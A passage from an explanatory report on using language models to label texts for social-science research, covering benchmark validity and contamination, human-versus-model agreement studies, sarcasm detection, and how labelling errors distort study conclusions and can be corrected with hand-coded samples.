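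Experts may not find the posts as easy as Haman intended. Haman cites research by Bojić and colleagues in which both people and models were unreliable at detecting sarcasm. But the sarcasm in ContentBench may be more obvious than the sarcasm in that research, since each post is supposed to contain a mismatch between praise and evidence that is clear, at least to readers who know some statistics.

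Haman reviewed all 1,000 posts with the labels in view, and no other human checked the labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how much a visible label can influence people. They had 410 online workers assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, and showed some of them a model's suggestions. Those workers were no faster than the others, but they often adopted the suggestions and, in most conditions, reported more confidence in their work. The models scored significantly higher when the team evaluated them against these workers' labels.

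The experiment probably overstates the risk for ContentBench, because the experiment's themes were more open to interpretation than the difference between praise and mockery, and Haman, unlike the workers, was looking for mistakes. But a reader who knows that a post is supposed to be sarcastic will look for the sarcasm. Haman's check would probably catch a question labelled as praise, but it would be less likely to catch a post that the jury labelled sarcastic and a fresh reader would take at face value.

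Haman calls the review a "sanity check" and plans tracks with human reference labels. He concludes, citing Schroeder and colleagues, that benchmarks should keep reference labels clearly separate from model outputs. For the existing track, that would mean asking people to code the posts without seeing the labels.

### What a blind human coding would settle

Four people with research training could code all 1,000 posts using the same short definitions. They should not know the jury's labels or the number of posts in each category, since a coder who knew that 60% were sarcastic would tend to expect sarcasm. They should also be able to mark a post as unclear. At 30 seconds per post, each person would need a little over eight hours.

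The coders' agreement with one another would show whether the posts are as clear as Haman believes. Comparing their most common label for each post with the jury's would give the first direct estimate of how often the jury is wrong. Where the labels differed, the coders could discuss the post to find out whether they had made a mistake or had a good reason to read it differently.

Coding every post would be worth the effort because the top scores are so close. If the coders and the jury agreed on all 1,000 posts, they would very probably disagree on less than 0.3% of similar posts. Perfect agreement on a random sample of 100 would only show that they probably disagree on less than 3%, and 3% is more than the gap between the first and eleventh models. ContentBench's website already has a quiz that people can take without seeing the labels first, but it contains only 20 sarcastic posts. Someone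 who matched the jury on all 20 could still disagree with it on up to 14% of such posts.

The same data would allow a fair comparison between models and people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge (2025)* proposes leaving out one coder at a time and using the others' majority label as the reference. Researchers can then see whether the model matches that reference as well as the omitted person does. With 60% of the posts in one category, they would need the test's correction that gives more weight to posts in rarer categories.

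If trained researchers agreed with the jury's labels but crowd workers did not, the labels would be valid only for expert readers. Researchers studying how the public understands such comments would need different reference labels. But blind coding could not show how well models handle real comments, because the posts would still be synthetic and mostly clear.

### Testing later models on public posts

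Models developed since Haman published the posts may have trained on both the posts and the labels. Bean and colleagues consider such contamination likely even when developers act in good faith, because training data includes so much of the public web. They note that models did much worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Yuan and colleagues also found signs that contamination had raised some models' scores on two public tests written by people.

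Some exposure may have begun before publication, because Google may have used the prompts that Haman sent through its free tier. The prompts contained the posts but not the jury's labels, so this is less worrying than the public release of both.

Contamination would be hard to notice on ContentBench because good models already score close to 100%. If a future cheap model matched 99% of the labels, a researcher about to use it on 50,000 new comments could not tell from the score whether it recognises this kind of sarcasm or has only memorised the posts.

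Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some test items private and adding a canary string, a distinctive text that helps developers find a benchmark in their training data and remove it. Haman has released all 1,000 posts, but future tracks could keep some private.

For the current track, researchers can write new posts with Haman's published prompt and compare a model's scores on the old and new sets. The new posts might be harder, so researchers should also test models that predate the track's release, such as the downloadable versions of Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B. If those models scored 98% on both sets while a newer model fell from 99% to 90%, memorisation would be the likely explanation. The new posts would also need reference labels, which blind human coders could supply.

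## How models and human coders compare on real research texts

Strong models match human labels on published political science datasets far less often than the best cheap models match jury labels on ContentBench. In May 2026, Hilbig ran nine models on 34 tasks from such datasets, and the most accurate model matched 78% of the labels on average. It is hard to judge how many of the other 22% are the model's mistakes without knowing how well people do on the same material.

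### Thirty-four political science tasks

Hilbig's tasks include deciding whether a tweet is uncivil, which side a statement takes, what kind of protest a news story reports and which policy area a manifesto sentence belongs to. The texts and labels come from published studies and public datasets. For nearly every task, Hilbig drew 500 texts, sent each to every model in a separate request with the same instructions, and compared the answers with the existing labels.

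The local models in the table ran on Hilbig's laptop, and the commercial ones on their providers' servers. The agreement column leaves out one task in which a text could have several labels.

| Model | Type | Mean F1 | Mean agreement with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Commercial | 0.668 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Commercial | 0.660 | 77.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Local | 0.648 | 77.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Commercial | 0.647 | 77.2 |
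| Gemma 4 26B | Local | 0.639 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Commercial | 0.632 | 74.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Local | 0.629 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | Local | 0.608 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Local | 0.593 | 74.4 |

Scores varied much more between tasks than between models. The best F1 on a single task ranged from 0.97, for judging whether one statement about an event follows from another, to 0.46, for spotting populist rhetoric in Italian manifestos. GPT-5.5 came first on 13 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on eight, and six other models split the remaining 13. GPT-5.4 Nano, the cheapest OpenAI model in the test, did best at sorting terrorist attacks by type and judging the tone of political adverts.

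Models scored lower on tasks with more complex codebooks. Hilbig counted a task as simple if it had a short prompt and fewer than three categories in regular use, and as complex if it had at least eight categories or allowed several labels per text. Average F1 fell from 0.70 on simple tasks to 0.57 on complex ones for the commercial models, and from 0.67 to 0.52 for the local models. ContentBench, with five categories and one-sentence definitions, would be in the middle group.

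GPT-5.4 Nano produced its 16,425 labels for about $4, while GPT-5.5 would cost about $71 at list prices. For 50,000 texts, the costs would be roughly $12 and $216. Both are well above the $5.10 for ContentBench's winner, partly because some of Hilbig's codebooks run to more than a hundred lines and partly because Hilbig let the OpenAI models reason before answering. For the extra $204, GPT-5.5 would raise F1 by an average of 0.028, with no gain on some tasks, so it makes sense to try the cheaper model first.

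### Why these scores cannot be subtracted from ContentBench's

Hilbig's best F1 of 0.668 and ContentBench's 99.8% agreement measure different things, so the gap between them does not mean that models do 33 points worse on real texts. Percent agreement counts every text equally. For a yes-or-no task, Hilbig's F1 measures only how well a model identifies the "yes" texts. For a task with several categories, it is macro-F1, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones.

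F1 and agreement differed widely on the Italian manifestos, where the best model had an F1 of 0.455 but matched 90.4% of the labels. For 500 sentences, these figures imply that the model correctly identified 20 populist sentences, correctly classified 432 others as not populist and made 48 mistakes. Agreement counts both kinds of correct answer, so it is (20 + 432) / 500, or 90.4%. F1 leaves out the 432 sentences correctly classified as not populist, so it is 2 × 20 / (2 × 20 + 48), or 0.455. A program that never labelled anything populist would have had about the same agreement and an F1 of 0.

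Likewise, GPT-5.5 matched 94.6% of the labels when it sorted answers from the British Election Study into 50 topics, but its macro-F1 was 0.547. Most answers probably fell under a few common topics that the model recognised easily, while mistakes on a handful of rare topics lowered the average.

Agreement is the fairer comparison, although it also depends on how many categories a task has and how common each one is. The highest agreement by any task's top-ranked model was 97.2%, on two tasks, while ContentBench's top six models all exceeded 98%. Weaker models can't explain the lower agreement on the research tasks, because GPT-5.5 is far more capable than any model on ContentBench's leaderboard. The difference must come from the texts, the codebooks or the labels, so a researcher should not expect a model that scores 99% on ContentBench to do as well on a typical research dataset.

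Two of Hilbig's tasks reuse tweets about content moderation from a study by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli. GPT-5.5 matched 95% of the labels for relevance, compared with 59% to 83% for GPT-3.5 Turbo in the original study. The comparison is rough because the two studies scored different selections of texts. The training data of newer models may also have included these public labels, which Hilbig could not rule out for several of the tasks. On the writer's stance, the leading model matched only 65% of the labels.

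### Models on a researcher's own computer

All five local models ran on one Apple laptop with 32 GB of memory, with no fee per text.

Hilbig compared the best local model with the best commercial model on each task. The local model did as well or better on nine of the 34 tasks, and its F1 score was 0.015 lower on average. The two scored almost the same on simple tasks, at 0.735 and 0.740, but the gap grew to 0.05 on complex ones. These comparisons overstate the performance of both kinds of model, because Hilbig picked the best models after seeing the scores. When a single local model, Gemma 4 31B, was used for every task, it scored 0.020 lower than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on average, and its difference from GPT-5.5 was small enough to be due to chance.

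Local models take longer. Gemma 4 31B needed about 29 minutes for a typical task of 500 texts, so 50,000 texts would take about two days on the laptop. Gemma 4 26B needed about seven minutes, or about 12 hours for 50,000, and its F1 was only 0.009 lower.

Putting ten texts in each prompt made the local models 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast and hardly changed their average scores. But it failed badly on some tasks. Gemma 4 26B gave unusable answers for 72% of a set of Mexican requests for government information, and in a separate test GPT-5.5 did so for 68% of news stories about protests. Both tasks had long codebooks. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues found that most models could handle a hundred tweets at once, but this may not hold for long instructions. A trial run of a few dozen prompts would reveal such failures.

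### Longer texts and open survey answers

Models did worse on anthropologists' descriptions of rituals. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 567 excerpts about 73 cultures and asked them to annotate 115 features of each ritual. The best average F1 was 0.41. The better models scored above 0.60 on features that writers usually state outright, such as dancing or a funeral, but below 0.30 on those a reader must infer, such as psychological discomfort.

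The typical excerpt had about 650 words, eight times the length of a ContentBench post. Longer excerpts led the models to report more features that were not there. The models had only brief definitions, and Goodall and colleagues acknowledge that a codebook with worked examples might have helped. A single expert supplied almost all the labels, so the study could not measure how closely a second expert would have agreed with those labels.

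The models did better on open survey answers. In *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, Hudde and Taflinger (2026) used 1,419 answers from young Americans about whether they would date a supporter of the other political party. The two researchers agreed on a label for each answer, using 15 categories such as "unwilling because of different values". Two student assistants and eight models then coded the answers using the same two pages of instructions.

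The students' kappa against the researchers' labels was 0.65 and 0.66. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.72 and cost about $1.70 for the whole set. GPT-5 Nano and Mistral Small 4, among the cheapest models tested, did considerably worse than the students. When Hudde and Taflinger added 200 labelled answers to the prompt as examples, every model improved except GPT-5 Nano, which also did badly on ContentBench. The students did not get those examples, so only the results without them compare models and people fairly.

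### How often people agree with each other

Nakamura and colleagues compared human coders with models and with each other, using texts from 14 published political science studies. For each study, they took one yes-or-no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent, and drew 100 texts at random. Thirteen models and three doctoral students then coded those texts with the same codebook.

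The three students' reliability varied widely. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for attacks in campaign messages but −0.02 for emotional language in parliamentary speeches, where they agreed on 53% of the texts. The table splits the studies into two groups of seven by how well the students agreed. The models' figures are their average agreement with the students and exclude Mistral 7B, an older small model that did much worse.

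| Studies | Alpha between people | Alpha between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer tasks (alpha between people above 0.4) | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Less clear tasks (below 0.4) | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

On the less clear tasks, every model in the table agreed with the students more than the students agreed with one another. This can happen if the students made different choices on doubtful texts and the models' choices tended to fall in between. The higher agreement does not mean that the models were right.

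It also doesn't mean that the labels were good enough to use. Hayes and Krippendorff call an alpha of 0.76 modest, and the students exceeded that in only one of the 14 studies. Alpha can be low despite high agreement when a category is rare, and in four of the studies the students agreed on more than 85% of the texts even though alpha was below 0.45. But 53% agreement on emotional language is too low under any correction for rare categories, so a model that codes such a concept only as reliably as a person isn't reliable enough for research either.

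The three students were Nakamura, Tan and Yean, who wrote the paper. They knew what the study was testing. They also coded without training or discussion, so they probably set an easier standard for the models to meet than a trained team would have. To check their coding, they compared it with the original coders' labels in three of the studies, and they disagreed with those coders no more than with each other.

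ContentBench reconstructed the codebooks from the published articles with help from GPT-5.5, which is another possible weakness. Vague instructions could have made the human coders perform worse and the models look better by comparison. ContentBench therefore repeated the test on three more datasets that had detailed codebooks and labels from the original researchers.

In one of these, on nostalgia in party politics, the original coders' average alpha with one another was 0.56. GPT-5.5 reached 0.54 with those coders, and Gemma 3 27B, which anyone can download, reached 0.57. In another, with three categories, the original coders reached 0.45, and both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 0.44. Weaker models did not always match the original coders' agreement, but the main result does not seem to depend on the reconstructed codebooks.

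Other studies of real texts have reached similar results. In *AI and social science* (Nucita, Penna and colleagues, 2026), three researchers sorted Facebook posts by two Italian universities into eight kinds of public communication. The researchers often disagreed, and the models matched them about as well as the researchers matched each other. *Radical climate protests*, a study of German news coverage, found the same for GPT-4 Turbo's labels of readers' comments and news articles. That study compared the model with the majority label of three people, which is easier to match than any one person's label because the other two can outvote one person's mistake.

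Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 crowd workers, gave each 20 texts from one study, and disabled copying and pasting to make it harder to use a chatbot. The crowd workers agreed with the students much less than most of the models did, on both clear and unclear tasks. This supports Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli's 2023 finding, and the comparison doesn't assume that anyone's labels are correct.

### The texts that divide people

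Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether texts that are hard for people are also hard for models. They set aside one student at a time and called a text clear if the other two agreed on it and ambiguous if they did not. They then checked how often the models' labels matched those of the student set aside.

On the clearer tasks, the models matched that student on 89% of the clear texts and 66% of the ambiguous ones. On the less clear tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%. Some of the drop from clear to ambiguous texts would occur whatever the models did, because the third person's answer is hard to predict when the first two have disagreed.

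The models' disagreement with one another is better evidence, since it does not depend on any person's label. If a share p of the 13 models answers yes, the disagreement score for that text is

2p(1 − p),

which is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On the clearer tasks, the average score was 0.075 for texts on which all three students agreed and 0.250 for the rest. A score of 0.250 is about what an 11-to-2 split would produce. The less clear tasks showed nearly the same increase.

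Experts also disagreed more on the texts that the models disagreed on. Nakamura and colleagues took texts from two of the studies, one on climate change in United Nations speeches and one on the conditions attached to World Bank loans. From each study, they picked the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which the models agreed least. Five political scientists with doctorates then coded these texts. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts with the most model agreement and 60% of the time on those with the least.

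The comparison used only 40 texts, and these were the extremes, so the contrast would be smaller in an ordinary sample. Still, 60% is not much better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. If a researcher sent the texts on which the models disagreed to a single expert, a second expert would often reject that expert's labels. Two or more experts would have to code these texts and discuss their differences, or the researcher could include the uncertainty in the analysis by giving a range of results for ambiguous texts, as Nakamura and colleagues propose.

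Agreement among the models was a better sign that their labels would match the experts'. On the texts where the models agreed most, their labels still differed from the experts' about one time in ten, and the experts differed from one another nearly as often.

Disagreement can also come from the codebook, which a researcher can fix. In one of the studies with low agreement, three students coded whether advisers to American presidents in the Cold War were discussing an adversary's domestic politics. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When the students coded the same 100 texts again, their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with the students, but two small ones, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

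The students' improvement may overstate the effect of the new codebook, because they had seen the texts before and had written the new rules themselves. The models had neither advantage, so their improvement is stronger evidence that the codebook helped. But this is only one study, and better instructions may help less with a concept that people understand in several ways.

Haman's very short definitions worked on ContentBench because the posts were written to fit them. On real texts, spending a few hours on the codebook could matter more than choosing between two good models, and a small model may be unable to follow the more detailed codebook. Someone who picks a cheap model with a short prompt should therefore test it again after adding rules.

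### Sarcasm outside ContentBench

People often disagree about what is sarcastic. Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, asked 33 people, most of them academics with doctorates, to rate 25 sentences from 1 (not sarcastic) to 5 (overtly sarcastic). Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.25, compared with 0.95 for ratings of how positive or negative another 25 sentences were. Seven models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, rated the same sentences, and the alphas among them were also 0.25 and 0.95.

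The team wrote some of the sentences and adapted others from existing research collections, so none were real posts. Haman also used invented posts, but the result was very different. One reason is that these sentences gave readers little context, whereas the posts in ContentBench mention weak evidence that undercuts their praise. For example, "You've really outdone yourself this time" can be a compliment or an insult, depending on what prompted it.

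The rating scale also made agreement harder. Two people who both find a sentence sarcastic might rate it 3 and 5, which counts as a disagreement, whereas both would choose "sarcastic critique" in ContentBench. The ratings were bunched towards the sarcastic end too, which tends to lower alpha. The figure of 0.25 therefore doesn't mean that people would fail on Haman's posts.

GPT-4's sarcasm ratings also varied from day to day. Bojić and colleagues ran every model on three successive days. On a measure where 1 means perfectly stable ratings, GPT-4 scored 0.30 for sarcasm and 0.99 for sentiment.

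Models have struggled with sarcasm in other kinds of language too. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025), GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 67% on speech transcripts, which omit the tone of voice that often signals sarcasm. *Small Wins Big* (2026) tested models on equal numbers of sarcastic and sincere texts that mix Hindi and English. Without examples in the prompt, Phi 4 got 60% right and Llama 3.1 got 50%, the same as guessing.

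The models in these results all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better on real sarcasm. But a high ContentBench score is weak evidence that they do, because the benchmark's posts contain a clue to the sarcasm that real remarks often lack. A researcher studying replies on social media could give the model both the reply and the post it answers, and should give human coders the same context.

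### Whether human labels are the right standard

Agreement between people can also mislead, because coders may share a mistake. To look for such mistakes, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had an outside expert judge human and model coding without knowing which was which. The texts were 2,560 messages that schoolteachers had sent to an AI system. The codebook had 72 items, such as "grading" and "unit planning", and a message could receive any number of them.

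Three coders with backgrounds in education completed three rounds of practice and discussion before coding the messages. Five models received the full codebook, with definitions the coders had written.

Because a message could have several codes, Liu and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of codes two coders shared by the number of different codes they used between them. If one coder chose "grading" and "feedback" and the other chose "grading" and "unit planning", they shared one code out of three, for a score of 0.33. The score does not correct for chance, so it cannot be compared with Nakamura and colleagues' alphas.

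On this measure, people averaged 0.52 with each other and 0.30 with the models. The people had spent three rounds of discussion learning to code alike, and the models had not taken part. Some of the difference could therefore reflect habits the people had picked up from one another rather than better coding.

The expert, a former schoolteacher with a doctorate in education, had not worked on the coding. For each of 555 messages, the expert saw one person's codes and one model's codes in random order and could prefer either set, accept both or reject both. The expert preferred one set in 515 cases, choosing the person's codes 265 times (51.5%) and the model's 250 times. The 95% confidence interval for the human share is 47% to 56%, so the expert may have a slight preference in either direction, but a large one is unlikely.

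The overall split was even, but results varied widely between models. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 59% of decisions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 58%, GPT-5.5 in 49%, GPT-4o in 40% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Each figure is based on only about a hundred decisions, and the two best results could be due to chance. If Liu and colleagues had tested only the weaker models, the expert would have appeared to favour the human coders, so the overall result applies to these five models, not to models in general.

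The results for individual codes suggest that trained people can agree and still be wrong. The three coders agreed fairly well on when to use a code for language and literacy skills, with a score of 0.48. The expert sided with the model in 61% of the cases where only the model had used that code, and with the person in 30% of the cases where only the person had used it. The coders seem to have settled on a narrower meaning than the expert thought right. Discussion between coders can spread a misreading as well as a correct one. ContentBench also risks shared misreadings because the three models on its jury are similar.

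On other codes, such as "tiered scaffolding" (adjusting support to pupils' different levels), the expert clearly favoured people. In disputed cases, the expert endorsed this code 86% of the time when a person had applied it and 27% of the time when a model had applied it. Teachers rarely name the technique in a message, so a coder has to recognise it from what the teacher asks for. Liu and colleagues conclude that 15 of the codes need human coders and that models would do better than people on 12.

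Those lists are tentative because half the codes had 18 or fewer disputed cases and only one expert judged them. A second expert might have sided with the coders' narrower definition, and the study doesn't show how often two experts would have agreed. The expert's preference is in effect another human label, although the expert chose without knowing which labels came from people and which from models.

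Latent class analysis compares coders without choosing a judge to decide which labels are correct. It treats the true category of each text as unknown and estimates every coder's error rates from the pattern of all the coders' labels. *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach* applies this method to Canadian tweets about public health measures. Five people had coded 801 of the tweets for sentiment, with poor agreement (a kappa of 0.44).

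By this estimate, a language model found 63% of the tweets that opposed the measures, while most of the human coders found between 54% and 61%. But the model also wrongly flagged 16% of the other tweets, while each human coder wrongly flagged at most 6%.

In its simplest form, latent class analysis assumes that coders make mistakes independently, so it can classify shared mistakes as correct answers. For example, if five people all misread the same joke, their label would still outweigh a model's correct one.

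## When small labelling errors change a study's conclusion

Researchers use individual labels to estimate how common a category is, or whether it is more common in one group than in another. A model that labels almost every text correctly can still get these estimates badly wrong.

### Errors in a rare category

Suppose 2% of 50,000 posts are sarcastic. A model correctly labels all 1,000 of them, but it also labels 1% of the other 49,000 posts as sarcastic, which adds 490. The model is 99% accurate, but the researcher counts 1,490 sarcastic posts and reports a share of 2.98%, about 1.5 times the true figure.

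The general relationship is

measured share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share),

where the false-positive rate is the share of texts outside the category that the model wrongly puts in it. When a category is rare, almost every text is outside it, so even a tiny false-positive rate adds many wrong labels to a few right ones. If half the posts were sarcastic, the same 1% rate would only raise the measured share from 50% to 50.5%.

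Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If the model also missed 490 of the sarcastic posts, its accuracy would fall to 98%, but the measured share of sarcastic posts would be exactly 2%. The estimate would improve even though the model was less accurate and nearly half the posts it labelled sarcastic were sincere.

ContentBench provides little evidence about very low false-positive rates, because only 400 of its posts are not sarcastic. A model that labelled none of the 400 as sarcastic could still have a false-positive rate of up to 0.7%. A rate of 0.7% would turn a true share of 2% into a measured share of 2.7%.

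### Errors that differ between groups

In the earlier example of economists and sociologists, missed sarcasm created a false difference between two groups. False positives can do the same. Suppose 10% of the posts in each of two groups are sarcastic. The model finds all of them, but it also labels as sarcastic 1% of the non-sarcastic posts in one group and 4% in the other, perhaps because people in the second group praise papers more effusively. The measured shares are 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 10.9% and 10% + 0.9 × 4% = 13.6%. The study reports a 2.7-point difference that does not exist, although the model labelled about 98% of the posts correctly.

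Coding more posts only makes this false difference look more convincing. In a standard test, its p-value is 0.07 with 1,000 posts in each group and below 0.0001 with 5,000 in each.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a medical study to show how much the pattern of errors matters. Half of 10,000 simulated patients received a new antibiotic, which multiplied the odds of a bad reaction by about 2.7. Three simulated annotators then labelled the patients' notes for reactions.

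| Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | × 1.9 |
| Misses 25% of reactions in treated patients, 1% in the others | 93.6% | × 1.4 |
| Misses 3% of reactions in treated patients, 30% in the others | 93.8% | × 4.2 |

The annotator with random errors made more than twice as many mistakes as either of the others, but its labels gave the estimate closest to the true effect. Yang and Wang chose the error rates to illustrate this possibility, so the simulation doesn't show how often it happens.

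### Changing the model in real studies

Yang and Wang also replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from several models. One study was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 American schools. Trained raters' scores of the pupils' essays gave an effect size of 0.44. Scores from eight models gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35, so the choice of model could nearly double the estimated effect. All eight effects were positive and statistically significant, so a researcher asking only whether the programme worked would have reached the same conclusion with any of the models.

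A model can agree more closely with human raters and still reproduce a study's result less accurately. The scores from gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.73, but produced only a modest effect. The scores from Gemma 3 27B had a correlation of 0.65 and came closest to the original result.

The other study used crowd workers' labels to analyse economic news on Russian state television, and found that the channel tended to credit Russian officials with good news. Some models' labels reproduced this finding. Others suggested the opposite, that the channel tended to blame officials for bad news.

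Research on which jobs are most exposed to AI has a similar problem. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading models score the same work tasks with the same rubric. The average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models. When the team used the scores in a statistical analysis, the estimates for individuals varied 2.4-fold, and those for counties ranged from a significant negative effect to a positive one that was not significant.

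None of these comparisons shows which model was right, and the human raters in the reading trial may also have made mistakes. But a reader who sees results from only one model cannot tell how much those results depend on the choice of model.

### How often the conclusion changes

Baumann and colleagues measured how often model labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including tweets, news articles, party manifestos and survey answers. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing more than 13 million labels.

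The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One example is whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. The team tested every hypothesis with the human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. A model's labels led to a wrong conclusion if they did one of three things:

- produced a significant difference where the human labels showed none (a false finding);
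- hid a difference that was significant with the human labels (a missed finding);
- produced a significant difference in the opposite direction (a reversed finding).

Baumann and colleagues combined the three rates into one figure:

risk = (false findings + missed findings + reversed findings) / 2.

The rate of false findings covers only hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, while the other two rates cover only hypotheses with a significant difference. Halving the sum of the three rates gives both kinds of hypothesis equal weight. For GPT-4o, the best model in the test, the rates were 26.3%, 31.7% and 4.3%, for a risk of 31%. The smallest Llama model had a risk of 50%, hardly better than the 53% the team got by assigning labels at random.

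Random labels produced false findings only 8% of the time because their errors were unrelated to the groups. GPT-4o's rate was much higher, which suggests that its errors often differed between groups.

A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false finding. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination missed it in 98% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68%. Even with only the seven best models, false findings were possible for about 70% of hypotheses. A paper reporting such a result could look respectable because it would name a good model and a sensible prompt.

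High labelling scores gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task with 489 essays, some combinations reached an F1 of 0.93 and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. ContentBench scores would also have been a poor guide to this risk. Gemma 3 27B scored 97.1% on ContentBench and GPT-4o-mini scored 54.5%, but both had a 33% risk of a wrong conclusion in Baumann and colleagues' tests. ContentBench's overall score depends heavily on how well a model handles sarcasm, which matters little for sorting manifestos.

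These risks partly result from how the team defined a wrong conclusion. If a p-value moves from 0.04 to 0.06, the finding counts as missed even though the estimated difference has hardly changed. The rate of false findings approached 70% for hypotheses whose p-value with human labels was just above 0.05. But the problem goes beyond borderline cases. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, the size of that difference was off by 40% on average.

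The test also used old models, such as GPT-4o from 2024. The strongest models of late 2026 probably make fewer errors, so 31% may overstate the risk for a study that uses one of them. It is less clear that today's cheapest models do much better, because moving from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to one with 70 billion cut the risk by only five percentage points.

Baumann and colleagues found no link between this risk and how well human coders agreed on a task, but their data had little variation in agreement to compare with the risk. For most tasks, they had removed the texts on which the human coders disagreed, to make the human labels more trustworthy. Most tasks with a reliability figure then had a perfect one. The finding is also compatible with Nakamura and colleagues' evidence that models and people disagree about the same texts. A model could make few errors on clear texts,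 as Nakamura and colleagues would expect, and those few could still fall mainly in one group.

### What reduced the risk

Better prompts made little difference on average. The team's statistical analysis explained only 15% of the total variation, and detailed instructions and worked examples together accounted for well under 1% of that explained share. Asirvatham and colleagues likewise found that prompt wording hardly affects GPT's ratings. But someone could still try many prompts and keep the one that gives the result they want.

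Using a hand-coded sample to choose the best model for each task lowered the risk by about four points compared with always using GPT-4o. Human labels helped more when the team used them in the analysis itself. With only 100 randomly chosen human labels and no model, the rate of false findings was around 10%. Adding human labels to the model's labels without correction left the rate at 30% or more, because a few hundred correct labels cannot outweigh thousands of biased ones.

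Statistical correction reduced false findings to about the conventional 5%, but it made the estimates less precise and raised the rate of missed and reversed findings by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

That last result may not carry over to a study of 50,000 posts. Baumann and colleagues used at most about 10,000 texts per task, so 1,000 human labels covered at least a tenth of them, and often much more. In a collection of 50,000, they would cover 2%. A researcher could then find small differences in the full collection that would not show up in the hand-coded sample, and would have more to gain from combining the two.

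### Correcting an estimate with hand-coded posts

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a way to combine them, called design-based supervised learning. The researcher draws a random sample, has people code it, and uses the model's errors in the sample to correct the estimate for the whole collection. In its simplest form, the corrected label for text i is

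Ỹ<sub>i</sub> = Ŷ<sub>i</sub> + (R<sub>i</sub> / π<sub>i</sub>) × (Y<sub>i</sub> − Ŷ<sub>i</sub>).

Here Ŷ<sub>i</sub> is the model's label, Y<sub>i</sub> is the human label and π<sub>i</sub> is the probability of selecting the text for the sample. R<sub>i</sub> is 1 for texts in the sample and 0 for the rest, so a text that nobody hand-coded keeps the model's label.

In the example with 2% sarcasm, suppose people code 500 of the 50,000 posts, so π is 0.01. The sample will contain about five sincere posts that the model labelled sarcastic. For each of these, the human label minus the model's label is 0 − 1 = −1, and dividing by 0.01 gives −100, so each error in the sample represents 100 errors in the collection. Subtracting 500 for the five errors reduces the model's count from 1,490 to 990 posts, or 1.98%, which is close to the true 2%.

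A wrongly labelled post in the sample gets a corrected label of 1 − 100 = −99, which makes no sense for a single post. Corrected labels are useful only in averages and in analyses built on averages, such as regressions.

The method works whatever pattern the errors follow, because a random sample contains each kind of error in the same proportion as the whole collection, apart from chance variation. It requires the researcher to know every text's probability of selection, which can't be zero for any text. A researcher who hand-codes only the posts that look difficult can't use the result to correct the whole collection, because the other posts had no chance of being selected.

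Chance still affects how many errors the sample contains. With three errors instead of five, the estimate would be 2.4%, and with seven it would be 1.6%. The estimate's 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with about 1.2 for an estimate from the 500 hand-coded posts alone.

Without a model, the researcher would need to hand-code about 1,000 posts to get the same margin of 0.9 points. The model's 50,000 labels therefore save the work of coding about 500 posts, which online workers in the TikTok study would have done for around $42. A model with a tenth as many errors would reduce the margin to about 0.3 points, which would otherwise take 10,000 hand-coded posts. But a sample of 500 would then often contain none of the model's errors, and the researcher would have nothing to base the correction on.

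Choosing the sample differently can reduce the margin. In this example, all the model's errors are among the 1,490 posts it labelled sarcastic. The researcher could draw 250 posts from those and 250 from the other 48,510, and give each post the selection probability of its own group. About 82 of the first 250 would be sincere, and each would stand for only about six posts, so the margin would shrink to about 0.2 points. It would be wider if the model also missed some sarcasm, because each missed post in the second sample would stand for about 194 posts.

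The same correction removes the false difference between the groups with false-positive rates of 1% and 4%. With 250 hand-coded posts from each group, the corrected difference would be around zero, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points, compared with 5.3 points using the hand-coded posts alone. The corrected study would no longer report a false difference, but it would usually miss a real one of two points, which is the trade-off Baumann and colleagues found.

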